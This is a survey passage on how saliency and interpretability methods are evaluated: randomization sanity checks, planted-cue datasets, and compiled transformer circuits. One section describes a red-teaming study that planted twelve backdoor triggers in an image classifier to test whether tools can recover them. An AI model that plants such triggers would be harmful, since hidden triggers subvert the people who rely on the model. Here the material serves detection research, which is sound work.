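$$\begin{pmatrix}2/3&2/3\\1/3&1/3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2/3\\1/3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Now randomize the top layer, so that 90% of the relevance for "cat" goes to the second unit instead of 20%. In a network with one layer, the first pixel's share would fall from 0.8 to 0.1. In the network with eight layers it falls from 0.6669 to 0.6657.

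Each new column is a combination of the old columns with no negative coefficients, so it lies between them, and the angle between the columns cannot grow. Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of nonnegative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros, which would have no direction, and no two columns at right angles. The identity matrix fails the second condition, and multiplying by it repeatedly never brings the columns closer together. In simulations with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, products of nonnegative matrices converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

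The theorem covers the methods that use the $z^+$ rule: Deep Taylor Decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The evidence is mainly empirical for others, such as PatternAttribution and an LRP variant that also counts some negative contributions. Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random vectors backward through networks and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors, where 1 means the same direction. It reached at least 0.99 for every modified method they tested except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because discarding negative values on the way back is not a matrix multiplication, and Sixt and colleagues left its explanation to Nie and colleagues.

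Plain gradients, integrated gradients and GradCAM do not have this problem. Their calculations involve negative numbers, and negative entries can keep columns pointing in different directions. For example, perpendicular columns stay perpendicular however many times they are multiplied by a rotation matrix.

DeepLIFT is the exception. It passes back differences between the image and a reference image, and it keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, but negative weights mix the two. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well. They had predicted this from the theory, so it is better evidence for their explanation than the many failures.

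The theorem depends on the signs of the matrix entries, not on whether the weights are random, so it applies equally to trained networks. In a trained VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. The fault here is in the method rather than the testbed. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because standard datasets show one object per picture and because it is easy to attribute a strange map to the network.

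### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Randomization tests are now routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the label test as a standard metric. *LAYER* (2025), a medical study of low back pain, used the weight test to check that its saliency scores came from learned weights. The study's criterion was a significant drop in the average size of the scores. This is lenient, because a random network with weak outputs could cause the same drop.

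*GeoXplain* (2026) applied the cascading test to Aurora, a weather model. The maps lost all resemblance to the originals once the randomization reached the input layers, and the paper describes passing as necessary but not as proof of scientific validity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls both tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the network's weights as the seed for a random picture would pass both. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) also compared each map with the input to check directly for copying. On its weather model, integrated gradients did fairly well, unlike in earlier work on photographs.

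Whether a method passes still often depends on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 left the maps of a method called SplitLRP with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports the opposite kind of disagreement for a medical image classifier. After full randomization, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests failure, but the rank correlation of its patches was negative, and its top tenth overlapped with the original top tenth about as much as chance would predict. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values.

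Another possibility is that the weights affect the calculation but not the resulting map. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) found that the backward calculations of a trained and a randomized image classifier were nearly as far apart as those of two unrelated random networks. Yet the two classifiers' maps from one LRP-type method still had a rank correlation of 0.454. The method lost the information in its last step, when it reduced the calculation to one number per pixel.

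The same method can also pass on one network and fail on another. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the weight test on three object detectors. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on that network the method reduces to the plain gradient and passes easily. On Faster R-CNN, it produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM score even though the pattern had shifted across the image. Researchers have since used random networks to test other kinds of interpretability method, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the original image tasks confounded the test.

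## Whether guided backpropagation really failed

Guided backpropagation is the best-known method to fail the weight-randomization test, but several groups have since argued that the test is at least partly at fault. They criticize the images used, the score that compares the maps, the procedure for randomizing the weights, and the processing of the maps before the comparison. All of these can distort a result, but most of the distortions affect the good results of other methods more than the poor result of guided backpropagation.

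### Pictures with a single object

Many ImageNet photographs show one object near the center, and a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shows only a digit. The right map for a digit classifier therefore highlights the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a random network may also respond mainly to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps would then look alike even if the method had described both networks correctly.

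They present the argument as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The task determines which pictures the experimenter uses, and it also determines what the trained network learns. The picture and the network together determine the map. The network and the map are therefore connected directly and also by a detour through the task and the picture. To isolate the direct effect, one compares a trained and a random network separately for each task and then averages:

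$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(E(x;M_t)-E(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $E(x;M_t)$ is the map of picture $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $E(x;M')$ is the map for a random network, and the last factor is the probability that the picture belongs to task $t$. The original experiments covered only ordinary classification tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding, which is perhaps not the best word, because Adebayo and colleagues kept the picture fixed and changed only the weights. Any difference between the maps therefore came from the weights. But the graph does show that the effect of the weights can be close to zero on one task and large on another.

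To show this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks on which a trained network should depend on different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, half of the MNIST images are missing half of the digit, and the network only has to classify whether the digit is complete. On complete digits, the trained network's guided backpropagation map looked clearly different from a random network's. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it had been trained to identify.

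They also made pairs of small photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the class from the first group, so the network had to learn to ignore the second photograph. After further training on these pairs, a pretrained ResNet-18 image classifier reached a test accuracy of about 0.77, compared with 0.2 for guessing. For a pair showing an espresso and a baboon, its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. The maps of a random network and of the pretrained network without the extra training highlighted both photographs. Plain gradient maps did the same across the three networks, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer one method to the other.

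This result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. It is weak evidence for anything more precise, because the example maps come without similarity scores. The comparisons also don't show which layers made the difference. According to Nie and colleagues, the trained convolutional layers determine which patches drop out of a guided backpropagation map. Training on the pairs may have taught those layers to stop responding to baboons.

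A sharper experiment would put two output layers on top of the same convolutional layers, one for the digit and one for the added shape. If Nie and colleagues are right, guided backpropagation would produce much the same map for both outputs, and at least one of those maps would be wrong.

The original results also partly counter this objection, because plain gradient maps did change on the same pictures and networks. If both networks relied on the same object and the maps showed this correctly, the gradient maps should have stayed similar too. This reply works only if the gradient maps changed for a good reason, and the next objection gives grounds to doubt that they did.

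### How noise earns a good score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, looked at the formula for SSIM, the structural similarity index. In each patch it multiplies two factors. The first compares the average values of the two maps $A$ and $B$, and is never larger than 1 in size. The second compares their patterns:

$$\frac{C+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

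where cov stands for the covariance, var for the variance, and $C$ is a small constant. A low score after randomization counts as good. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and the whole score is at most

$$\frac{C}{C+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

For pixel values between 0 and 1, $C$ is usually 0.0009. With both variances at 0.05, the bound is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. A program that returned random pixels without using the network would get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues proved that, for given averages and variances, no map with a nonnegative covariance can do better in expectation. Several of them had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which the weight test also counts against, but the proof is short and easy to check.

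Most real maps are partly noise. Suppose that a pattern unchanged by randomization contributes 0.01 to the variance of each map, and that noise which differs between the two networks contributes the other 0.04. The covariance is then 0.01, and the second factor of the SSIM is 0.0209/0.1009, or about 0.21. Without the noise it would be 1. The method would look sensitive to the weights even though randomizing them had not changed the pattern.

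This matters for plain gradients because the gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they statistically resemble noise. Changing the similarity measure does not help. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for Spearman's rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalized maps. The mean squared difference should be about 2 for unrelated maps whose average is near zero, and it was close to 2 for gradient and integrated gradients maps.

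Noise makes maps less alike, so it can explain why other methods scored well, but not why guided backpropagation maps stayed alike. To reduce this noise, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing it with the randomized network's map. This made gradient maps considerably more alike but barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of that gap.

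### What randomization leaves in place

Adebayo and colleagues randomized networks from the top down, so most stages of their test compare the original with a network whose lower layers are still trained. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should then stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can respond to it either, whether trained or random. In their experiment with VGG-16, LRP maps marked the outline of a fish but not grass, skin or the surface of a lake, both before and after they randomized the upper layers. In an early, shorter version of their study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps.

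Units with large activations also tend to remain influential when the weights above them become random. Take a unit that receives 10 large activations and 90 small ones, each at most a tenth of the size of any large one, through random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Suppose that the large activations together push the unit up. By the theorem of Binder and colleagues, the chance that the small ones contribute even more is at most

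$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\sqrt{n_S/n_L}}=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{10}{3}\approx 0.09$$

where $K=10$ is the ratio of the sizes and $n_S$ and $n_L$ are the numbers of small and large activations. Parts of the picture that activate the trained layers strongly will therefore usually matter to the randomized network as well.

Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. The network had not changed much, so its maps should not have changed much either.

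How much similarity this justifies depends on which layer the experimenter randomizes. When Hedström and colleagues randomized only the top layer of VGG-16 or ResNet-18, accuracy fell to about 0.001, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. A faithful map can still leave the lake blank, but it should not show the fish unchanged. Suppose a unit that detects the fish's outline has an activation of 5 and its weight to the correct class is 2, so that it contributes 10 to the class score. If randomization changes the weight to −1, the unit contributes −5, and the fish now counts against the class. The map should show this change of sign. Binder and colleagues agree that the problem is worse when a test ignores signs.

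The same group compared the weight test with an occlusion test. They took the 30 patches of a photograph that a map rated highest, replaced them one by one with patches from a blurred copy, and measured how fast the class score dropped. The score should drop quickly if the map marks what the network relies on. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The weight test had ranked guided backpropagation below those three.

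The reversal shows that the two tests measure different things, but not that the occlusion test is the more reliable one. Blurring produces pictures unlike any the network has seen, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that altering the patches differently would give different measurements.

Another possibility is that both test results for guided backpropagation are correct. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) show in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that guided backpropagation, LRP with the $z^+$ rule and some related methods all discard negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the resulting map more like the input picture. They prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, such a map is approximately the picture itself, up to scale. This extends the result of Nie and colleagues, which covered guided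 backpropagation and assumed normally distributed weights. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which information from the picture the network uses, rather than how much each pixel matters. Such a map changes little when the weights are randomized because the alignment doesn't need trained weights, and blurring the patches it marks hurts the classifier because those patches contain much of the visible detail. An edge detector might do well in the occlusion test for the same reason, but Binder and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

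### Signs, black pixels and sentences

The first objection came within months of the short version of the original study, which had reported that integrated gradients maps hardly changed on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced this to two choices in the analysis. The study had dropped the signs of the values and included pixels that integrated gradients sets to zero regardless of the network. With an all-black baseline, these are all the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image.

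Shared zeros raise Spearman's correlation because they occupy the same low ranks in both maps. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both and the remaining values are positive and unrelated, the correlation works out at about

$$\rho\approx\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}$$

This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs in their experiments, the correlation fell to 0. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it leveled off near 0.4. They measured a similar correlation, 0.424, between two random vectors multiplied by the same picture.

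Sundararajan and Taly's correction was right, but their note concerns only integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation does not multiply anything by the input. They also wrote that they had not shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy, only that the test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the weight test on integrated gradients with and without the multiplication by the input. On the Inception classifier, omitting the multiplication roughly halved the maps' SSIM. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative, both versions changed completely, with a median cosine similarity near zero. Each word enters BERT as a long vector, so the values in the map have to be added up to give one number per word.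 Positive and negative values largely cancel in the sum, leaving little of the input's structure.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that results for images do not carry over to text, but the contrast looks smaller in their appendix. On Inception, Spearman's correlation also fell to about zero for both versions as soon as they randomized the last layer. Part of the difference between images and text therefore came from using different metrics, SSIM and cosine similarity. They still count guided backpropagation among the failures and attribute its failure to the way it modifies the gradient.

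### A revised test that reverses the ranking

Hedström and colleagues also designed a test that compares the entropy of maps rather than the maps themselves. They sort a map's values into 100 bins and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is 0 if all the pixels fall into one bin and about 4.6 if they are spread evenly. The score is the relative increase in entropy after the whole network is randomized, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The reasoning is that a map of a randomized network should contain less information and so look more disordered. By this measure, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input.

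This does not show that guided backpropagation passed. The histogram ignores where the pixels are, so rearranging them would not change the entropy. A plain gradient map already looks like noise when the network is trained, which probably leaves little room for the entropy to rise. Guided backpropagation starts from a partly empty map, and if Nie and colleagues are right, random filters return more of the picture. The entropy could then rise because the map copies the input more completely, which is the behavior that made people distrust the method.

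Random maps, a useful control, ranked lower in the entropy test than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still narrowly beat GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests on a scale where 1 means that a test's results hold steady under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. For one group of methods on MNIST, the original test scored 0.55 and the entropy test 0.69. For the same group on ImageNet with ResNet-18, both tests scored 0.58.

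They also tried randomizing from the bottom up, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. The outputs of all the methods changed more, and guided backpropagation no longer looked almost unaffected by the weights, but the ranking of the methods stayed nearly the same. One would expect this if guided backpropagation depends on the lower layers and largely ignores the upper ones.

### Insensitive to what?

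Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its maps, but they want researchers to use the test only to check whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested passes by that standard, since every map changed at least a little. Guided backpropagation and random pixels both pass, so the standard does not separate good methods from bad ones.

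It is more useful to ask which part of the network a method ignores. The claim that guided backpropagation is nearly insensitive to the last layers has held up much better than the claim that it is insensitive to the model as a whole, which is false and contradicted by both the paired photographs and the bottom-up results. Sixt and colleagues also found the insensitivity to the last layers in their own experiments, Nie and colleagues explained it, and the panda that became a busby showed it without any random weights. Explaining why a network chose one class over another requires those layers, so guided backpropagation does fail for that purpose. It may still help show which parts of a picture get through the convolutional layers.

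The case against LRP with the $z^+$ rule and its relatives is stronger, because the rank-one theorem makes no assumption about what the pictures show. A success on an engineered task would not contradict the theorem, since under the theorem the lower layers can still shape the map. For example, such a method could highlight only the espresso in a pair of photographs and give almost the same map for the class "banana".

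The claim that guided backpropagation is less sensitive than the plain gradient, and therefore worse, is much harder to defend. The difference between similarity scores of 0.2 and 0.6 may come from noise, shared black pixels, or a part of the network that really did not change. Nobody knows how similar a perfect method's maps would be before and after a network is partly randomized, so nobody can say which score is better. A map that stays the same while the network's accuracy falls to chance is easier to judge, because it cannot correctly explain both sets of predictions.

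## Image classifiers trained on a planted cue

A planted cue is a feature, such as a patch, a background or a watermark, that predicts the label in the training pictures. It provides a known answer to check saliency maps against, whereas randomizing a network's weights shows only whether the maps change. After training a classifier, the experimenter must add or remove the cue to confirm that the output depends on it, because a network doesn't necessarily use every cue in its training data. A method passes if it points to the cue.

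### Plain gradients on BlockMNIST

Plain gradient maps passed the weight-randomization test, but Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) showed in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that these maps can fail tests where the right answer is known.

Each picture in the BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same pattern of lines. The trained networks classified 99.99% of the test pictures correctly, and blacking out the null block almost never changed the predicted class. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

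Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the map for one picture also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other pictures. When they placed the digit in the top block of every picture, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit.

They also studied a much simpler dataset, in which each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. A network can solve this task by adding up the first five:

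$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

If $x_3=1$, only $x_3$ carries evidence about the class, but the gradient is 1 at all five positions. Shah and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, one of the solutions that training favors spreads its gradient evenly across positions. In practice, networks with 10,000 hidden units also spread their gradients evenly.

The gradient is calculated correctly here, since the sum would rise if $x_1$ rose slightly. The failure refutes a common reading of the map, that this prediction is based on the pixels with the largest gradients. A BlockMNIST network has to be sensitive to both blocks, because the digit could be in either. Shah and colleagues grant that its sensitivity to a digit that isn't there seems natural in hindsight, but the map would still mislead a user who wants to know what the network based its answer on. Correctly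 calculated values from other methods can be misread in a similar way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods, a positive value does not generally imply that increasing a feature increases the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the output is unaffected by the feature.

The null block may also have had some effect on the networks' output. Blacking it out left the predicted class unchanged, but the score for that class may have changed. Shah and colleagues tried five more methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and occlusion, and all five also highlighted the null block. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how much the score changes, so its maps suggest that the null block had some effect on the scores.

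Gradient maps are more reliable for networks that have had adversarial training, in which the training pictures include small changes chosen to cause errors. On BlockMNIST, the gradient maps of such networks highlighted only the digit. The ten-number example suggests why. An adversary who can change every number by 0.35 can lower the sum by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which turns 1 into −0.75 and reverses the answer. To withstand this, a network must ignore small values at each position, and its gradient at the empty positions is then zero. This helps someone who can choose how to train the network, but it does not make gradient maps of ordinary networks more reliable.

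Shah and colleagues found the same contrast on ordinary photographs. They trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. For two standard classifiers, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful whenever less than about 40% of the picture was kept. For adversarially trained classifiers, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. The experiment has no known answer to check against, and interpreting it requires assuming that the new networks learn the same features as the original classifiers.

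### Did the network use only the cue?

In BlockMNIST the null block contains no information about the class. Many other planted-cue datasets leave the network a choice.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests. A network trained on these pictures was 97% accurate on empty skies and forests. The researchers then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. Structural similarity (SSIM) to the ideal map was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods, and the researchers concluded that attribution methods can diagnose this kind of reliance on the background. The other two methods scored below 0.08. One of these, VarGrad, had the highest score, 0.98, in a looser comparison that weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background.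 Scores in that comparison partly reflect how similar a method's maps are to each other.

Guided backpropagation did about as well as the plain gradient on these images, although the same study confirmed that it hardly depends on the weights of the upper layers. A method that mostly reproduces the input image may pass such a test because the background fills most of the image.

The 97% shows that the background was enough for the network to classify the images, but the network may also have used the animals. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained on this dataset was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. A map that highlighted the bird might therefore have been correct.

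Zhou and colleagues made the original picture useless for predicting its label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, replaced the labels with coin flips, and then altered every picture labelled positive, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that ignores the alteration can only guess. The chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test pictures correctly is less than 1 in $10^{43}$, so a network that accurate must use the alteration.

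Of 100 networks trained in this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. On those networks, nearly all of a map's weight should fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates what each part of the picture contributes by adding it to many combinations of other parts. It put 69% of the weight in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average, where a random map would have put about 40%. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though a missing watermark was the network's only evidence for the negative class.

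Even this design does not guarantee that a correct map would score 100%. Suppose the alteration brightens the center of a photograph. A center with a brightness of 0.6 suggests alteration if its surroundings are at 0.4, but not if they are also at 0.6. A network that classifies well would compare the two, so a correct map would give the surroundings some weight. Statisticians call a feature like the surroundings a suppressor, because it has no relation to the label but makes another feature easier to interpret. The objection is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognize without comparing them to their surroundings.

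*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) uses a less demanding test, which compares the weight an attribution map gives the same object in two networks. Its benchmark, BAM, consists of 100,000 pictures of objects pasted into scenes, such as a dog in a bedroom. One network is trained to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A method should therefore give the dog more weight in the object network than in the scene network. The test doesn't require knowing exactly how much weight the dog should get in either network.

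BAM also includes two tests for false positives within a single network. If every scene contains a dog, the dog should receive less weight than the piece of scenery it covers. If the researchers compute a dog-shaped patch that barely changes the network's scores, adding that patch to an image should barely change the map. The ranking of the methods depended on which of the three tests Yang and Kim used.

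### Confirming a suspected cue and discovering an unknown one

The researchers in all these experiments knew which cue to look for. Someone who already suspects that a hospital tag affects a diagnosis hardly needs a saliency map, because they can compare the network's predictions with and without the tag, as Zhou and colleagues point out. People use saliency maps mainly to find cues they have not thought of.

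Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the two uses separately. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They then added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of them switched to the class with the planted cue. For a normal network, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every cue and class.

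The maps looked good when the cue was known and visible. The table gives the average similarity between each method's maps and a map marking only the tag, which is the correct answer for a network that relies on the tag. The first number in each pair is for networks that relied on the tag, and the second is for normal networks shown the same tagged pictures.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
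|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second numbers are a serious problem for the methods. On dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag better for a network that did not rely on it than for one that did. Someone who saw only the first numbers would have counted this as a pass. Adebayo and colleagues describe guided backpropagation as especially prone to false alarms. Its second numbers are high, but it also separates the two kinds of network about as well as any other method in the table. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

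To imitate a user who has never heard of the tag, they compared maps from networks trained with and without it, using pictures that didn't contain it. They concluded that no method would reliably alert such a user. This part of the evidence is harder to interpret because gradient maps are noisy. The two networks' gradient maps had a similarity of only 0.37 on hand X-rays, but two normal networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown cues. However, it also compares explanations from networks with and without the cue, and a real user usually has no clean copy of the network.

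In the same study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about possible cues, no method led people to reject the defective classifier. Its median rating was 3 among people who saw explanations and 4 among those who saw only its predictions. With a warning, only TCAV users rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures, so it helps confirm a cue the user already suspects. In the 2020 debugging study, 54 people had rated a classifier that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, their median rating was 3, the same as for a sound classifier.

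One experiment casts doubt even on using maps for confirmation. In a well-known case from 2019, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and researchers took this to show what the classifier had learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. Networks trained under the first condition relied on the watermark, since their score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer predicted the class.

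The maps barely depended on how the network had been trained. Five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average weight when the watermark was present and about the average weight when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this weight, while whether it had been informative or balanced during training explained 2% to 3%. An edge detector produced similar maps.

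Clark and colleagues then stored the same pictures with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 meant white. The pictures contained the same information, but several methods now gave the watermarked area less weight than the same area without the watermark. Multiplying by the pixel values probably explains much of this.

The result is weaker evidence against the methods than it first appears, for two reasons. First, a network that never saw a watermark in training can still react to one, and these networks were slightly less accurate on watermarked pictures, so some weight on the watermark was justified. Second, Clark and colleagues dropped the signs of the values. A network that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog" should differ from the others mainly in the direction of the watermark's effect, which absolute values cannot show. The result still undermines the usual practice of inferring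 from bright regions in a map that the network learned to depend on them.

### Finding trojans and hidden preferences

Feature synthesis tools do not need a picture that contains the cue. They construct pictures from scratch that push a network toward a given output, in the hope that the cue will appear in them. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested these tools by planting 12 trojans, which are associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, in an ImageNet classifier. Four were triggered by a small patch, four by a visual style such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object such as a fork.

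They first gave 16 saliency tools an easier task, with the patch already in the picture. Most struggled to mark it better than an edge detector did. Then they tried nine synthesis tools, two of them new. For each tool, 100 people looked at the synthesized pictures and picked the trigger from eight options. With the best tools, people did better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but no tool led to an average of 50% correct, and none worked for the style triggers.

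The network learned some triggers much more firmly than others. The patches produced the planted answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the ordinary objects did so in only 31% to 43%. A fork made the network answer "cicada" less than a third of the time, so a tool that failed to produce a fork had a weaker association to find. The style triggers worked in 82% to 100% of cases, so a weak association is less likely to explain the failures there. Casper and colleagues doubt that failing their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool, since they used only 12 trojans and one survey format. They also note that trojans tend to be stronger than natural bugs, which would make natural bugs harder to find. Choosing a trigger from eight options is also easier than naming it without any.

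These figures are now several years old. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a follow-up competition that used a single network with 16 trojans. One entry reconstructed the trigger, had a model describe it in words, and used the description to generate a clearer picture. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entries set a new record on the 2023 benchmark, but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remained difficult.

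*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent approach, in which a language model searches for the cue without being told what it is. The agent proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and starts again if the classifier's scores contradict its prediction. On a testbed of 130 classifiers with 18 kinds of cue, the agent's descriptions predicted the classifiers' behavior better than those of earlier automated methods did. Rather than training the classifiers to learn their cues, Li and colleagues combined an object detector with a second network that lowers the score when, say, a bird is not on a beach. This makes the correct answer unusually certain, but it means the testbed tests only whether a method can infer a cue from outputs, not whether it can find one in trained weights.

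An agent could also do well by guessing common biases, so Li and colleagues included unusual cues, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. The agent did worse on these, probably because its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was biased toward the stereotype. Newer models may do better. In five classifiers that needed two attributes together, the agent found both in 80% of cases. In five others, where either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped searching once it had found one.

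## Transformers built or trained to contain a known circuit

An experimenter who plants a cue knows what a classifier relies on, but not how the classifier works internally. To test a circuit finder, researchers therefore compile known steps into a network's weights or train a network to follow them. Compiled networks provide a more certain answer key, but trained ones are more realistic.

### How Tracr compiles a program

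Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, takes programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Gail Weiss and colleagues published this small programming language in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in a text. For the text "hello", the variable `tokens` holds the five letters and `indices` holds the numbers 0 to 4.

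RASP has two kinds of operation. An elementwise operation changes each value on its own, for example by multiplying every index by 3, and corresponds roughly to an MLP. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions and corresponds to an attention head. "Select" compares every pair of positions and records which positions each one will read from. "Aggregate" then averages the values at the selected positions. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, a position that selects the first two receives 15.

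The program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` makes each position look at itself and everything before it.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over those positions.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each node into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts, and arranges the parts in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, it fills in the weight matrices.

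For this program and a small alphabet, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. On the text "x a c x", the layers do the following:

| Layer | Operation | Values written for x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | none | nothing |
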